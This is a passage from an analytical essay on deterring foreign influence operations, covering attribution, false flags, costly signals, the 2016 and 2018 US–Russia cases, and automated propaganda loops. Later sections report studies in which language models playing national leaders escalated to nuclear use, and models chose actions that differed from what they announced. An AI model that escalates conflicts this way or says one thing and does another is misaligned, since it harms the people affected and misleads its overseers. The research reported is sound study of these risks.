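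If the victim blames a vulnerable attacker, it gains g. If it blames an attacker that blame can't hurt, it loses C, perhaps because it looks powerless. Doing nothing costs it n, for instance in public anger. A victim that has to guess should assign blame if its estimate of the chance that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

(C − n) ÷ (g + C).

With C = 4, g = 2 and n = 1, the threshold is 3 ÷ 6, or 50 per cent. If public anger raises n to 3 and the evidence stays the same, the threshold drops to 1 ÷ 6, or about 17 per cent. Ministers under pressure from voters can therefore have good political reasons to make an accusation that will probably fail.

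Blame deters an attacker only if it expects to lose more from being blamed than it gains from attacking, so blame never deters an attacker it can't hurt. Edwards and colleagues use this to explain Syria's response after Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Syria didn't immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. It presumably knew who had done it, but an accusation without punishment would only have made Syria look weak. In this model, when blame can't hurt the attacker, neither better attribution nor stronger defences will stop the attacks. The victim can only limit its own losses, for instance by calming public anger.

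Public blame sometimes disrupts an operation. Rid and Buchanan recount that Careto's operators began dismantling it within an hour of Kaspersky's report. When the security firm Mandiant exposed a Chinese military hacking unit in 2013, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for months. Belmark could therefore publish its evidence against the marketing firm and see how Arvia reacts before choosing anything harsher. Publishing would also let outsiders check the evidence, and they might find a mistake.

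### False flags

Attackers can exploit a defender's suspicions. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, Russian military intelligence carried out a cyberattack using North Korean internet addresses, according to American officials. Analysts first suspected North Korea because of technical clues and an obvious political motive. FBI intelligence later supported a confident attribution to Russia, according to E-International Relations. Baliga and colleagues find that the countries most worth imitating are those that attack often and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence pointing to such a country looks especially convincing.

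The Russian operation was meant to shift blame, but other false flags are meant to start a quarrel. In one documented case, Czechoslovak intelligence sent a parcel bomb to Strasbourg in 1957 to turn France against West Germany. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga warns that someone who wanted a war between the United States and China could stage a hack that looked Chinese. The case is hypothetical, but a promise of certain retaliation would make such a trick more attractive.

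Corland could frame Arvia for propaganda fairly easily. It could set up a company in Arvia, pay the marketing firm through it and order posts about rural hospitals. The marketing firm would be real, and its staff might believe they were working for Arvia's government. Belmark's investigators would find the same evidence they already have. Edwards and colleagues show how a third party can break a peace this way if the victim is confident enough to blame the wrong country and that country then has reason to attack in turn.

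### Retaliating automatically above a set level of confidence

Retaliating only when confidence in an attribution passes a set threshold can be reasonable. The defender in Baliga's model does this, and a rule that software carries out could be a more credible commitment than a minister's promise. The main problems are how to calculate the confidence and what rivals do once they know the threshold.

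Half the reports blaming Corland would be mistaken even though the analysts are 80 per cent accurate, so software that gave each of those reports 80 per cent confidence would be badly wrong. The software would have to account for how often every rival attacks and revise its figures whenever a rival changed its behaviour. Those rates are hard to estimate when most incidents have no known culprit.

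Even accurate figures would produce regular mistakes at this scale. Suppose that a system had handled the EEAS's 540 incidents in 2025 and retaliated in the 35 per cent with a named culprit. If those attributions were 95 per cent certain on average, about

540 × 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 9

retaliations would have hit the wrong government. A higher threshold would reduce the number, but it would also leave more attacks unpunished and let careful attackers plan to stay just below it. A government staging a false flag would do the opposite and plant enough evidence to exceed it. A figure of 95 per cent is not reassuring if an enemy supplied the evidence.

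Attribution is less reliable when a state retaliates quickly. Rid and Buchanan argued in 2014 that no technical routine can fully automate attribution, and that its quality falls when investigators have less time. AI has improved greatly since then and could now do much of the reading and comparing. But the most important fact may be who paid the marketing firm, and faster analysis won't reveal that if the evidence is in a bank record or known only to someone who hasn't talked. An automatic rule based on the early clues about the 1998 intrusions could have led the United States to retaliate against Iraq for what three teenagers did.

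Belmark could safely automate some responses, such as preserving evidence, warning platforms and alerting ministers. It would do better to set a minimum level of evidence for retaliating than a level that triggers retaliation automatically. The rule could forbid retaliation without at least two independent kinds of evidence, including some that a rival would struggle to plant. Even with that evidence, ministers would have to ask who else might want them to blame Arvia.

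## Can retaliation send a message the other side understands?

Even if Belmark's ministers blame the right government, Arvia's leaders still have to recognise the posts about army corruption as Belmark's answer to the hospital rumours. They also have to know that the posts would end if Arvia's campaign did, because otherwise they have no reason to back down.

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that communicating one's intentions is the hardest part of deterrence. He used the term "tacit bargaining" for how rivals can settle on limits without negotiating, through what they do and what they conspicuously avoid doing. Even enemies at war can have an interest in cooperating. In a passage reprinted in the Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he points out that the United States wanted Japan to have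 a government that could order its soldiers on the Pacific islands to surrender.

Tacit bargaining works only if each side can observe the other's moves, as the two Koreas could when their loudspeakers stopped broadcasting. If Belmark's fake pensioner accounts stopped posting, Arvia's analysts couldn't tell whether Belmark had called off the operation, a platform had removed the accounts, or Belmark had switched to accounts nobody had found yet.

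### Cheap campaigns as signals of resolve

Arvia's leaders might understand the message and still think Belmark is bluffing. A costly signal is an action that conveys resolve because a state without that resolve would be unwilling to take it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they make a threat in public, so that voters will punish them for backing down. They sink costs when they pay for something in advance, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

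A covert campaign can't tie a government's hands at home, because voters don't know about it. It has to convince the other side through sunk costs, which AI has reduced. Suppose a bluffing government gains 10 if the other side believes it is resolved, while a resolved one gains 15 because it cares more about stopping the interference.

| | Gain from being thought resolved | Left over if the campaign costs 12 | Left over if it costs 2 |
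|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved government | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Bluffing government | 10 | −2 | 8 |

At a cost of 12, only a resolved government runs the campaign, so Arvia can be sure that Belmark is resolved. At a cost of 2, an unresolved government runs it too, so if Arvia thought beforehand that there was an even chance that Belmark was resolved, it still thinks so afterwards.

This remains true even if the cheap campaign does more harm. Arvia may stop because the posts hurt, without learning whether Belmark would go further. Because the campaign costs so little, Arvia can easily believe that Belmark will send more fake accounts but can't easily infer that it would do anything else. Belmark could bring the total cost back to 12 by running six campaigns at once, but that would look much more like an escalation than running one.

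*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two mechanisms to Fearon's: instalment costs, which a government will have to pay in future, and reducible costs, which it has already paid but can offset by carrying out its threat. In experiments, all four mechanisms made a threat more credible when the costs were high. When the costs were low, only reducible costs did better than a free signal. Belmark might create a reducible cost by buying advertising space in advance that would be wasted unless it ran the campaign, though Arvia would have to know about the purchase.

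Besides money, Belmark could lose accounts that took months to build and face a scandal like the one over the Pentagon's anti-vaccine posts. AI has done little to reduce the damage from either, so a campaign that visibly sacrificed valuable accounts could still show resolve. But Arvia can't see how much money or time Belmark spent on the accounts. If anyone can make similar ones cheaply, Arvia will probably assume that Belmark did.

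### Secrets that rivals share

A rival can sometimes get the message even when retaliation is secret. In *Secret Wars*, Carson argues that governments have often hidden their part in a foreign war to keep it limited. Soviet and American pilots fought each other over Korea, for example. According to a review in Lawfare, rival powers in Carson's cases often knew what each other was doing and colluded in keeping it secret. Their leaders then faced less pressure at home to retaliate, and each could take the other's silence as a sign that it wanted to avoid a larger war.

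Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* that secret action can show resolve. O'Rourke (2017), reviewing their work in *Article Review 76*, describes three reasons they give for a rival to believe such a signal: covert action uses up resources, risks provoking the other side to escalate, and exposes leaders to political trouble at home. Their evidence comes from Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan.

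O'Rourke accepts much of this but points out that open action usually involves more of all three, so choosing secrecy could look weak. She counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and only six overt ones. She argues that in most of the covert cases, leaders ruled out an invasion because the stakes were too low. Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that a rival will ignore open options that a leader could not realistically have used, and will compare covert action with diplomacy or doing nothing. That answer wouldn't help Belmark much if Arvia knew that Belmark's cabinet could have imposed sanctions but chose fake pensioners instead.

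O'Rourke also asks how a target would know that a covert action is meant as a signal. This is a bigger problem for propaganda than for air combat. A pilot knows when another aircraft is shooting at him, but Arvia may never notice the pensioners. CIA analysts missed the KGB's joke with the jazz magazine, even though it was a single booklet designed to be recognised.

Thousands of accounts acting at once would be easier to notice but no easier to interpret. AI agents vary their wording and change subject as they learn what gets attention, so Arvia's analysts might read an important message into a topic that no minister chose. The rivals Carson describes could also keep a secret because few other people were in a position to reveal it, whereas platforms and AI companies regularly expose networks of fake accounts. His argument probably holds for a small operation aimed at a few officials, but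 not for a swarm on a public platform.

Belmark could make its reply clear by having its intelligence chief tell his Arvian counterpart which accounts are Belmark's and what would make Belmark stop using them. But Arvia could then publish this admission whenever it liked.

### Claims that nobody can check

A government can also claim that it can hit back hard. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) adds such claims to a single-attacker version of the attribution model by Baliga and colleagues. The defender's ability to retaliate is either high or low, and only the defender knows which. Before the attacker decides what to do, the defender sends it a message that takes no resources to send and may be false.

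The defender can't always tell the truth in equilibrium. If attackers believed every claim of strength, weak defenders would often want to claim strength too. But messages can still be partly informative. In one example, 40 per cent of defenders are strong and always say so, while weak defenders claim to be strong 44 per cent of the time. The attacker attacks with 71.5 per cent probability, compared with 77.2 per cent in an equilibrium where messages carry no information.

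The formulas behind this example show that claiming strength deters the attacker less than admitting weakness does. The attacker attacks 87 per cent of the time after a claim of strength and 41 per cent of the time after an admission of weakness. A defender that claims strength retaliates whatever its evidence shows, so the attacker expects punishment even if it holds back, whereas a defender that admits weakness retaliates only when the evidence points to an attack, which gives the attacker a reason for restraint. Arvia likewise has to believe that Belmark will leave it alone if it stops.

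The size of the benefit depends on the comparison. With the same numbers, the model has another equilibrium in which messages carry no information and the attacker attacks only 41 per cent of the time. Signalling can also help a defender while encouraging attacks, which Welburn and colleagues call "anti-deterrence". In their second example, the probability of attack rises from 26 to 73 per cent, yet the defender's average loss falls slightly, from 0.260 to 0.249, because it punishes fewer innocent rivals and more of the attacks come when it can hit back hard. But a strong defender in this example recovers nine-tenths of its loss by retaliating, and posts about army corruption would be unlikely to undo that much of the damage from the hospital rumours.

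Welburn and colleagues were writing about cyber weapons, which can become useless once a government demonstrates them. With propaganda, Arvia already knows that Belmark can produce posts, but it can't check whether Belmark controls accounts that Arvian conscripts trust. Belmark can't prove that it does without revealing the accounts.

### Warnings to Moscow in 2016

During the 2016 election, US officials could talk to Russia's leaders directly but still couldn't tell whether their warnings had worked. The third volume of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* records at least five direct warnings before the vote. At a summit in China on 5 September, President Obama told Putin to stop and threatened serious but deliberately vague consequences if Russia went further. On 7 October, Susan Rice, his national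 security adviser, gave the Russian ambassador a written message threatening economic harm far beyond anything Russia had yet experienced. Putin replied about a week later, denying involvement and mentioning that Russia was a nuclear power.

The administration considered punishing Russia before the election but decided against it. Officials didn't know whether Russian hackers could alter voter registrations or even vote totals, and feared that punishment would prompt them to try. "We didn't want to preemptively poke the hornet's nest," Rice told the committee. Officials also worried that public warnings would make Americans distrust the election, which they thought was what Russia wanted.

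Rice believed the warnings had some effect, because she saw no sign of further hacking or falsified information before the election. But the committee later found that Russia had continued to release stolen e-mails, run fake social media accounts and probe election systems. Days before the vote, Russian military intelligence sent more than 100 e-mails containing malware to election officials and organisations in Florida. Five Republican senators called the administration's threats hollow, but the committee concluded only that the warnings "may or may not have tempered" Russia's activity. Putin may have dropped a plan to interfere with the voting itself, or may never have had one.

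The threat's scope was also unclear. Rice said it applied to steps beyond those officials already knew about, but officials did not yet know how large the social media campaign was. Russian leaders could easily have concluded that they could continue the campaign unpunished.

On 29 December, the United States punished Russia by expelling 35 Russian officials, closing off two Russian compounds and sanctioning nine organisations and individuals. The State Department blurred the connection with the election by giving the harassment of American diplomats as the reason for the expulsions. Obama also had only three weeks left in office. Christina Segal-Knowles, an economic adviser at the White House, told the committee that sanctions depended on psychology, and that officials couldn't promise what the next administration would do.

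### The Internet Research Agency in 2018

Before the 2018 congressional elections, Cyber Command contacted people at the Internet Research Agency and told them it had identified them. On election day, it cut off the agency's internet access, according to US officials quoted in The Moscow Times' *U.S. Disrupted Russian Trolls on Day of November Election* (2019). A Russian news outlet tied to the agency described a less effective attack in Meduza's *News agency tied to Russia's ‘troll factory’ says it was targeted* (2019). It said the attack had disabled two of the four hard drives in an office server and erased rented servers in Sweden and Estonia, but that its site had stayed online. Both sides had reasons to exaggerate in their own favour.

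Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, thought Cyber Command's operation against the Internet Research Agency was meant both to stop any election-day activity and to show that the United States would do the same again (quoted in Axios, *Reading Cyber Command's message to Russia*, 2019). Others saw no message in it. The Cipher Brief's *Taking Down Russian Trolls is My Kind of Cyber Attack* described it as a narrow operation to stop a particular opponent at a particular time. Buchanan (2019), in *What to Make of Cyber Command's Operation Against the Internet Research Agency*, also saw it as an attempt at denial rather than deterrence.

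Russia interfered much less in 2018 than in 2016, but Buchanan warns against giving Cyber Command all the credit. It may have blocked the only operation Russia had planned, or several, some of them still secret. Russia may also have chosen to stay fairly quiet, perhaps to save its efforts for the 2020 presidential election. Public information isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Buchanan told Axios that Russia was unlikely to misread this operation, although governments have "no shared understanding of what cyber actions mean". By contacting the staff, Cyber Command had made it unusually clear who was acting and why.

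American officials later made threats through the press as well, telling reporters that they were developing information warfare tactics against Russia's senior leaders and elites to deter interference in 2020. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) interpreted this as tying hands, because the public would now expect a response. That seems too strong, since many of the disclosures came from unnamed officials, whom a president can disown more easily than his own speech.

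### Choosing a reply

Retaliation in kind is one of several replies open to Belmark. The table compares six by how well they communicate, what drawbacks they have, and what they achieve if Arvia misses or ignores the message.

| Reply | Can the target recognise it as a reply? | Main cost to the sender | Effect if the message fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert retaliation in kind | Often not, without a private admission | Trusted accounts, and reputation if exposed | Probably small |
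| Open counter-messaging | Yes | Small | May correct the story for some people |
| Public exposure | Yes | Intelligence sources, and more attention for the story | Warns voters and platforms |
| Sanctions and indictments | Yes, if the government states the reason clearly | Trade, strained alliances, counter-sanctions | Restricts the people and firms named |
| Disruption of the operators | Usually, if the sender identifies itself | Methods that may not work again | Stops work for a short time |
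| Defence at home | Not applicable | Money and political effort | Makes later operations less likely to succeed |

Covert retaliation is a worse signal than almost any other response. Open counter-messaging is just as cheap and much clearer. For example, the French foreign ministry runs an X account called French Response, which answers false claims about France under the ministry's own name, so it is clear who is replying and to what. But because the posts are so cheap, they don't show that France is willing to do more, and a government that enjoys public arguments may welcome the attention.

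Exposure can hurt more if it threatens something the other government wants, as the Active Measures Working Group found with Gorbachev. Sanctions show resolve better because they usually hurt the sender too. In 2016 the US Treasury thought that the remaining measures strong enough to matter would also harm the United States or its European allies. The State Department expected expulsions to hurt the United States too, because it would lose some of its own diplomats in return. The Stimson Center (2025) argues that cyber deterrence depends mainly on political resolve, because companies can help trace an attack but only governments can impose sanctions.

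Unlike indictments, sanctions also give a government something it can readily offer to lift. Belmark could publish its evidence, freeze the marketing firm's assets, and promise to release them after an election without interference. Dropping a criminal case in a bargain would be harder to defend, especially where prosecutors are independent. Indictments may still deter individuals. After Cyber Command contacted the Russian operatives, former intelligence official Andrea Kendall-Taylor suggested that even an unstated threat of sanctions might discourage some people from such work, Task & Purpose reported.

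Disruption and defence don't depend on Arvia understanding anything. If Belmark's platforms remove the hospital rumours within an hour, the campaign fails even if Arvia's leaders never learn why. A government unsure how its rival thinks therefore has a strong reason to spend on defence first.

### Whether open societies lose more

An exchange of propaganda may also hurt one country more than the other. Democracies let foreigners speak to their voters fairly freely, and they hold elections on dates an attacker can plan around. Their governments also depend more on being believed. If a newspaper exposes a democratic government's fake accounts, ministers have to answer to parliament and the press. A closed regime can block foreign platforms and keep its own operations out of the domestic news. On this argument, a democracy will usually be hurt more than a dictatorship when they use fake accounts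 against each other, even if both post equally often.

But closed regimes often behave as if they have more to fear from outside information. The Soviet Union jammed foreign radio for decades, and North Korea calls loudspeaker broadcasts an act of war. Russia's response to news of Cyber Command's operation suggests a similar fear. *U.S. Cyberattacks May Be Doing Putin a Favor* (Bershidsky, 2019) describes how the Kremlin cited the threat of American attacks to promote a "sovereign internet" law. The law would let the government filter or cut off traffic at Russia's borders, at an estimated initial cost of $380 million.

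The operation probably didn't cause the law. Russia's parliament had given the bill preliminary approval on 12 February 2019, two weeks before The Washington Post reported Cyber Command's operation. The Kremlin also had domestic reasons to want the filters, since it had spent months failing to block the messaging app Telegram. Still, the news gave the Kremlin a convenient argument for the law, and Bershidsky expected ordinary Russians to bear most of the consequences.

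A democracy may suffer more harm from an exchange of influence operations, while a dictatorship is more afraid of one. Fear is more useful than harm for deterrence, but it can also lead a regime to react harshly or cut its citizens off from the outside world. A democracy would then lose its best way of reaching them.

A democracy can also exploit that fear without fake accounts, because accurate news can worry a closed regime just as much. If Arvia were such a regime, Belmark's journalists could report on corruption in its army under their own names, and Arvia's generals would know where the story came from. They might then demand that Belmark's government stop the reports in return for an end to the hospital rumours. The government could switch off a loudspeaker or shut down its own fake accounts, but it could not honestly promise to silence a free press.

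## Could an exchange of propaganda lead to a military crisis?

An exchange of propaganda can become a military crisis only if people who control weapons react to it. Leaders might believe a false story, or angry voters might push them to act. Generals might mistake a propaganda campaign for the start of an attack, and a government that can't respond effectively with its own propaganda might choose a more severe response. The evidence is stronger for some of these routes than for others. Software that retaliates without human approval could speed up any of them.

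### A minister who believed a fake story

The clearest case of false content changing a leader's behaviour dates from December 2016. A website called AWDnews claimed that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan "with a nuclear attack" if it sent ground troops to Syria. The article named Moshe Ya'alon, who no longer held the job, and its first paragraph contradicted its headline, according to Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016). Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed it anyway and tweeted that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry tweeted back that the report was entirely false, and the two governments seem to have taken the dispute no further.

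AWDnews belonged to a network of more than 70 sites promoting Iranian propaganda, according to Reuters' *How Iran spreads disinformation around the world* (2018). Reuters could not determine whether Iran's government was behind the sites. AWDnews's story had reached a minister in a nuclear-armed state, even though the site had only about 12,000 visitors a month.

The story changed what Asif said, but there is no sign that it changed what either country's forces did. Pakistan and Israel are far apart and were not in a crisis at the time. A similar mistake about India, made when troops were already on alert, would have been much more dangerous.

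Asif was quicker to react in June 2025, when AI-generated videos suggested that Pakistan might use its nuclear weapons to defend Iran against Israel. Dawn's *Disinfo on nuclear backing for Iran swiftly dispelled* reported that he and the foreign minister promptly rejected the idea. In The Media Line's *Pakistan Denies Rumors of Nuclear Strike Against Israel*, a Pakistani security official accused Indian social media activists of spreading such rumours to "avenge their recent humiliation" in that year's fighting. The official had an obvious motive to blame India. If the accusation was true, the fighting led to the propaganda rather than the reverse.

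### Public anger and the fighting of May 2025

False stories can also affect leaders through their voters. The political scientist James Johnson argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that public pressure might push leaders, especially inexperienced ones, into actions they would otherwise avoid. His main example is the 2019 crisis, when a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir came during a heated election. He says disinformation on social media inflamed the public and led to Indian military retaliation against Pakistan. But the attack and the election would have put any Indian government under pressure to respond, and Johnson doesn't show that the government would have held back without the false posts.

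On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck back on 7 May, and the two countries fought with missiles, drones and aircraft for several days before a ceasefire. False claims about the fighting drew millions of views on X, according to ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025).

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2025) concluded that online disinformation "fed into real-world escalation". The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pak N-clash* reported that a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) described the India-Pakistan conflict as hit by AI-generated disinformation and warned that it could have "easily spiralled". In Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI report highlights growing nuclear threat as modernisation accelerates*, SIPRI's Matt Korda blamed the danger on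 the combination of third-party disinformation and strikes on military sites connected with nuclear weapons.

These warnings describe what might have happened. Nobody seems to have identified a strike that either government ordered because of a false report. A real massacre started the crisis, and SIPRI itself later found that both sides "took deliberate steps" to keep the fighting conventional, according to Newswav's *India, Pakistan developing new nuclear weapon delivery systems*. Present evidence shows that false content accompanied the decisions to fight, but not that it caused them. It may have made the fighting harder to stop, but that is also difficult to show.

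False claims might even make it easier for states to stop escalating. A speaker in the Stimson Center's *Disinformation and Crisis Escalation in South Asia* (2022) suggested that disinformation helps an Indian government to "satisfy the domestic outrage" at its inaction towards Pakistan. If voters believe their air force has already won, ministers have less need to order another raid.

### AI-made fakes in the wars with Iran

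During the June 2025 fighting between Israel and Iran, Iran's state broadcaster Press TV posted a fake video of a missile hitting Tel Aviv and quickly deleted it, according to EDMO's *The First AI War*. Other users shared an AI-generated crater as proof of an Iranian strike, although an art account had posted it before the war. A rumour that Pakistan had sent Iran 750 ballistic missiles came with AI-generated footage of trucks that had no drivers.

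After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, unverified footage of explosions again filled social media feeds, according to *Disinformation in Warfare in the Age of AI and Synthetic Media* (Khan and Dad, 2026). Censorship in the region left people with few reliable reports to check the footage against.

In both wars, these fakes accompanied decisions that governments had already made. They could still have influenced later decisions, but a government with satellites and its own damage reports has little reason to choose targets based on Instagram posts. Civilians without those sources were much easier to fool.

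Some of the propaganda seems to have come from outsiders. In March 2026, The Express Tribune's *Coordinated disinformation campaign using fake Iranian accounts targets Pakistan* reported that operators in India and Afghanistan were posing as Iranians and portraying Pakistan as hostile to Iran. The newspaper is Pakistani, and its report doesn't establish that any government was responsible. If Pakistan had retaliated against the apparent source, it would have targeted Iran.

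### Mistaking a campaign for the start of an attack

Strategists use the term catalytic escalation for cases where a third party sets two rivals against each other. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, imagines a third party hacking a state's nuclear command system under a false flag. The victim mistakes the intrusion for the first stage of a rival's attack and reacts. In a shorter essay, he adds that a third party could spread false reports of missile launches during a crisis.

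Johnson's closest real example is a false alarm in 2018, when a phone alert mistakenly told people in Hawaii that a ballistic missile was on its way. He suggests that North Korea could imitate such an alert to cause panic. The 2018 alert frightened the public, but American forces had their own warning systems and did not retaliate. A country with poorer sensors, or one whose leaders rely heavily on social media, would have less protection.

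*Influence and Escalation*, by Hersman, Brewer and colleagues for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is the most directly relevant study. It examines eight hypothetical crises, four involving Russia and four involving China. Both countries use influence operations partly because they are militarily weaker than the United States and want to limit the risk of escalation. But the operations increasingly reach infrastructure, institutions and elites that the United States considers vital, and CSIS warns that assumptions about their potential to escalate "may not prove sound". The scenarios show how a misreading could happen, but not how likely it is.

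Timing would matter a great deal for Belmark. In a quiet month, Arvia's generals could treat complaints about army corruption as a nuisance. If the same accounts told conscripts to abandon their posts while Belmark's navy was leaving port, the generals might reasonably conclude that an attack had begun, even if Belmark's ministers had intended only to discourage Arvia from mobilising.

Leaders can answer propaganda with force even when they understand the situation correctly. North Korea fired artillery after South Korea resumed its loudspeaker broadcasts in 2015, and Romania had Radio Free Europe bombed in 1981. Both governments knew who was broadcasting and objected to what their own people could hear. These cases are better evidence that propaganda can lead to violence than any of the recent fakes.

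### When software answers software

Automated systems have driven each other to extremes in the US stock market. On 6 May 2010, share prices that were already falling dropped another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. US regulators concluded that a large investor's program had helped cause this "flash crash". The program was selling 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of the market, at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

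Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. High-speed trading software buys some of them, tries to resell them, and trades them back and forth with other software. If this raises the volume to 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although no new buyers have arrived. It treats the extra trading as demand, even though its own sales helped to create it. Experts have disputed how much this program mattered, and a London trader later admitted placing fake orders that day, but the feedback itself is easy to understand.

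Propaganda systems could make the same mistake. Suppose that Belmark and Arvia each use software that counts hostile posts and answers every 100 with 120, and that each reply takes ten minutes. If Arvia's side begins with 100 posts at midnight, then by six in the morning, after 36 replies, the latest batch contains

100 × 1.2³⁶ ≈ 71,000 posts.

Neither cabinet has made a decision overnight, and each system has correctly recorded a huge increase in hostile activity. If ministers had to approve each reply and took a day each time, the same 36 steps would take more than a month. The ministers would probably notice well before the end that most of Arvia's posts were answers to Belmark's.

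Requiring a person's approval helps only if that person has time to consider refusing. An officer who spends one minute on each of 500 proposed posts needs more than eight hours and may never consider whether the whole exchange makes sense. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that officials may come to rely on an AI adviser and carry out its proposals with little thought, in effect leaving the software in charge. It would be better for a minister to approve each change in scale, target or method than for a clerk to approve each post.

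The stock market also had authorities that could intervene. When the futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, prices steadied, and other exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at the most absurd prices. Arvia and Belmark have no common authority that can pause both systems. A platform could suspend the accounts it finds, but it can't make people forget a forged order they have already read.

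Tens of thousands of extra posts would not in themselves be a military crisis, and they might have few readers. The danger is greater if the software has instructions to escalate, for example by forging a mobilisation order, whenever hostile activity doubles.

### Language models in simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues tested what language models do when they make the decisions themselves. In each simulation, eight imaginary countries, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models tested showed some escalation, most of them even when the simulation began without a conflict. In rare cases, they used nuclear weapons. Those models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

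Newer models also escalated. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows how deadlines changed the results.

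| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% |

GPT-5.2 was restrained until it faced defeat by a fixed date, then escalated sharply. Its opponents were unprepared because they had learned to expect restraint. A government that tested such a system only in open-ended crises could easily think it was safe.

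Payne also added accidents, in which the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. The opponent saw the action but never learned that it was unintended. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear threats only a quarter of the time. No model ever made a concession, although eight were available, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender.

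The game's rules explain part of this. The side that acted more aggressively in a turn generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game, so a concession could hardly help a model win. Real leaders who gain territory this way can lose an election, an ally or a city as a result.

Models looked much more cautious when asked for advice on a single decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on many versions of 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

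The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers matched in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, some of a model's answers recommended a nuclear option and others a non-nuclear one. Models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. The language of the question can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models, and some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

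Simple instructions can reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the 2024 experiment with one small model. Telling it to consider de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and making its output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. But if fewer than 50 extra words can reduce a model's escalation, the opposite instruction might increase it just as easily, and an official who wanted a tougher answer could write one.

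Unlike a government, the models in these simulations had no voters and no generals who might refuse an order, and they couldn't phone an ally or wait a week for better intelligence. Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so their results can't show whether officials would be steadier. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but those promises don't cover propaganda. A government might therefore let software decide how to respond to propaganda, and it could learn little about how the software would behave from these experiments, which concentrate on military crises.

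### What nobody has tested

Some researchers think that warnings about AI and war go well beyond the evidence. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) complains of "a great deal of hype" and argues that AI will have no uniform effect on deterrence. Writing as Erica Borghard, she had earlier argued with a co-author that cyberattacks are poor tools for escalation. AI could help a government read a rival's intentions more accurately, which should make mistakes less likely. It could also add uncertainty, because outsiders can't easily tell what a rival's system can do or why it acted.

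CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* makes a similar complaint about predictions of "flash wars" and describes one attempt to test them. In 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played through a crisis between two nuclear powers. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other had to act without knowing them. The groups' first responses didn't differ significantly, and most players combined diplomacy with economic, military or information measures. With so few players, however, the game could have missed a small or moderate effect. People also made all the decisions, so the game didn't test how two automated systems would react to each other.

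The sceptics are right about the record so far. A fake story provoked a nuclear warning in 2016, but the documented damage was limited to a few tweets, and the fakes of 2025 and 2026 mostly appeared after fighting had begun. But governments have had little time to connect automated propaganda to automated decisions, so the lack of a disaster is weak evidence of what would happen if they did.

Lonergan's account of deterrence also suggests that automation, while it may make a threat more credible, can undermine the assurance that complying will end the punishment. If Belmark's system reacts within minutes and nobody can reliably call it off, Arvia's leaders could end their campaign and still face another thousand angry pensioners the next day.

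## Can states agree to limit influence operations?

Arvia and Belmark could end their exchange by each promising to stop. Governments have made promises like this since 1933, usually in very broad terms, and have kept spreading propaganda. Narrower limits are more likely to hold if each side can tell when the other is cheating and both would lose something if the limits collapsed.

### Promises since 1933

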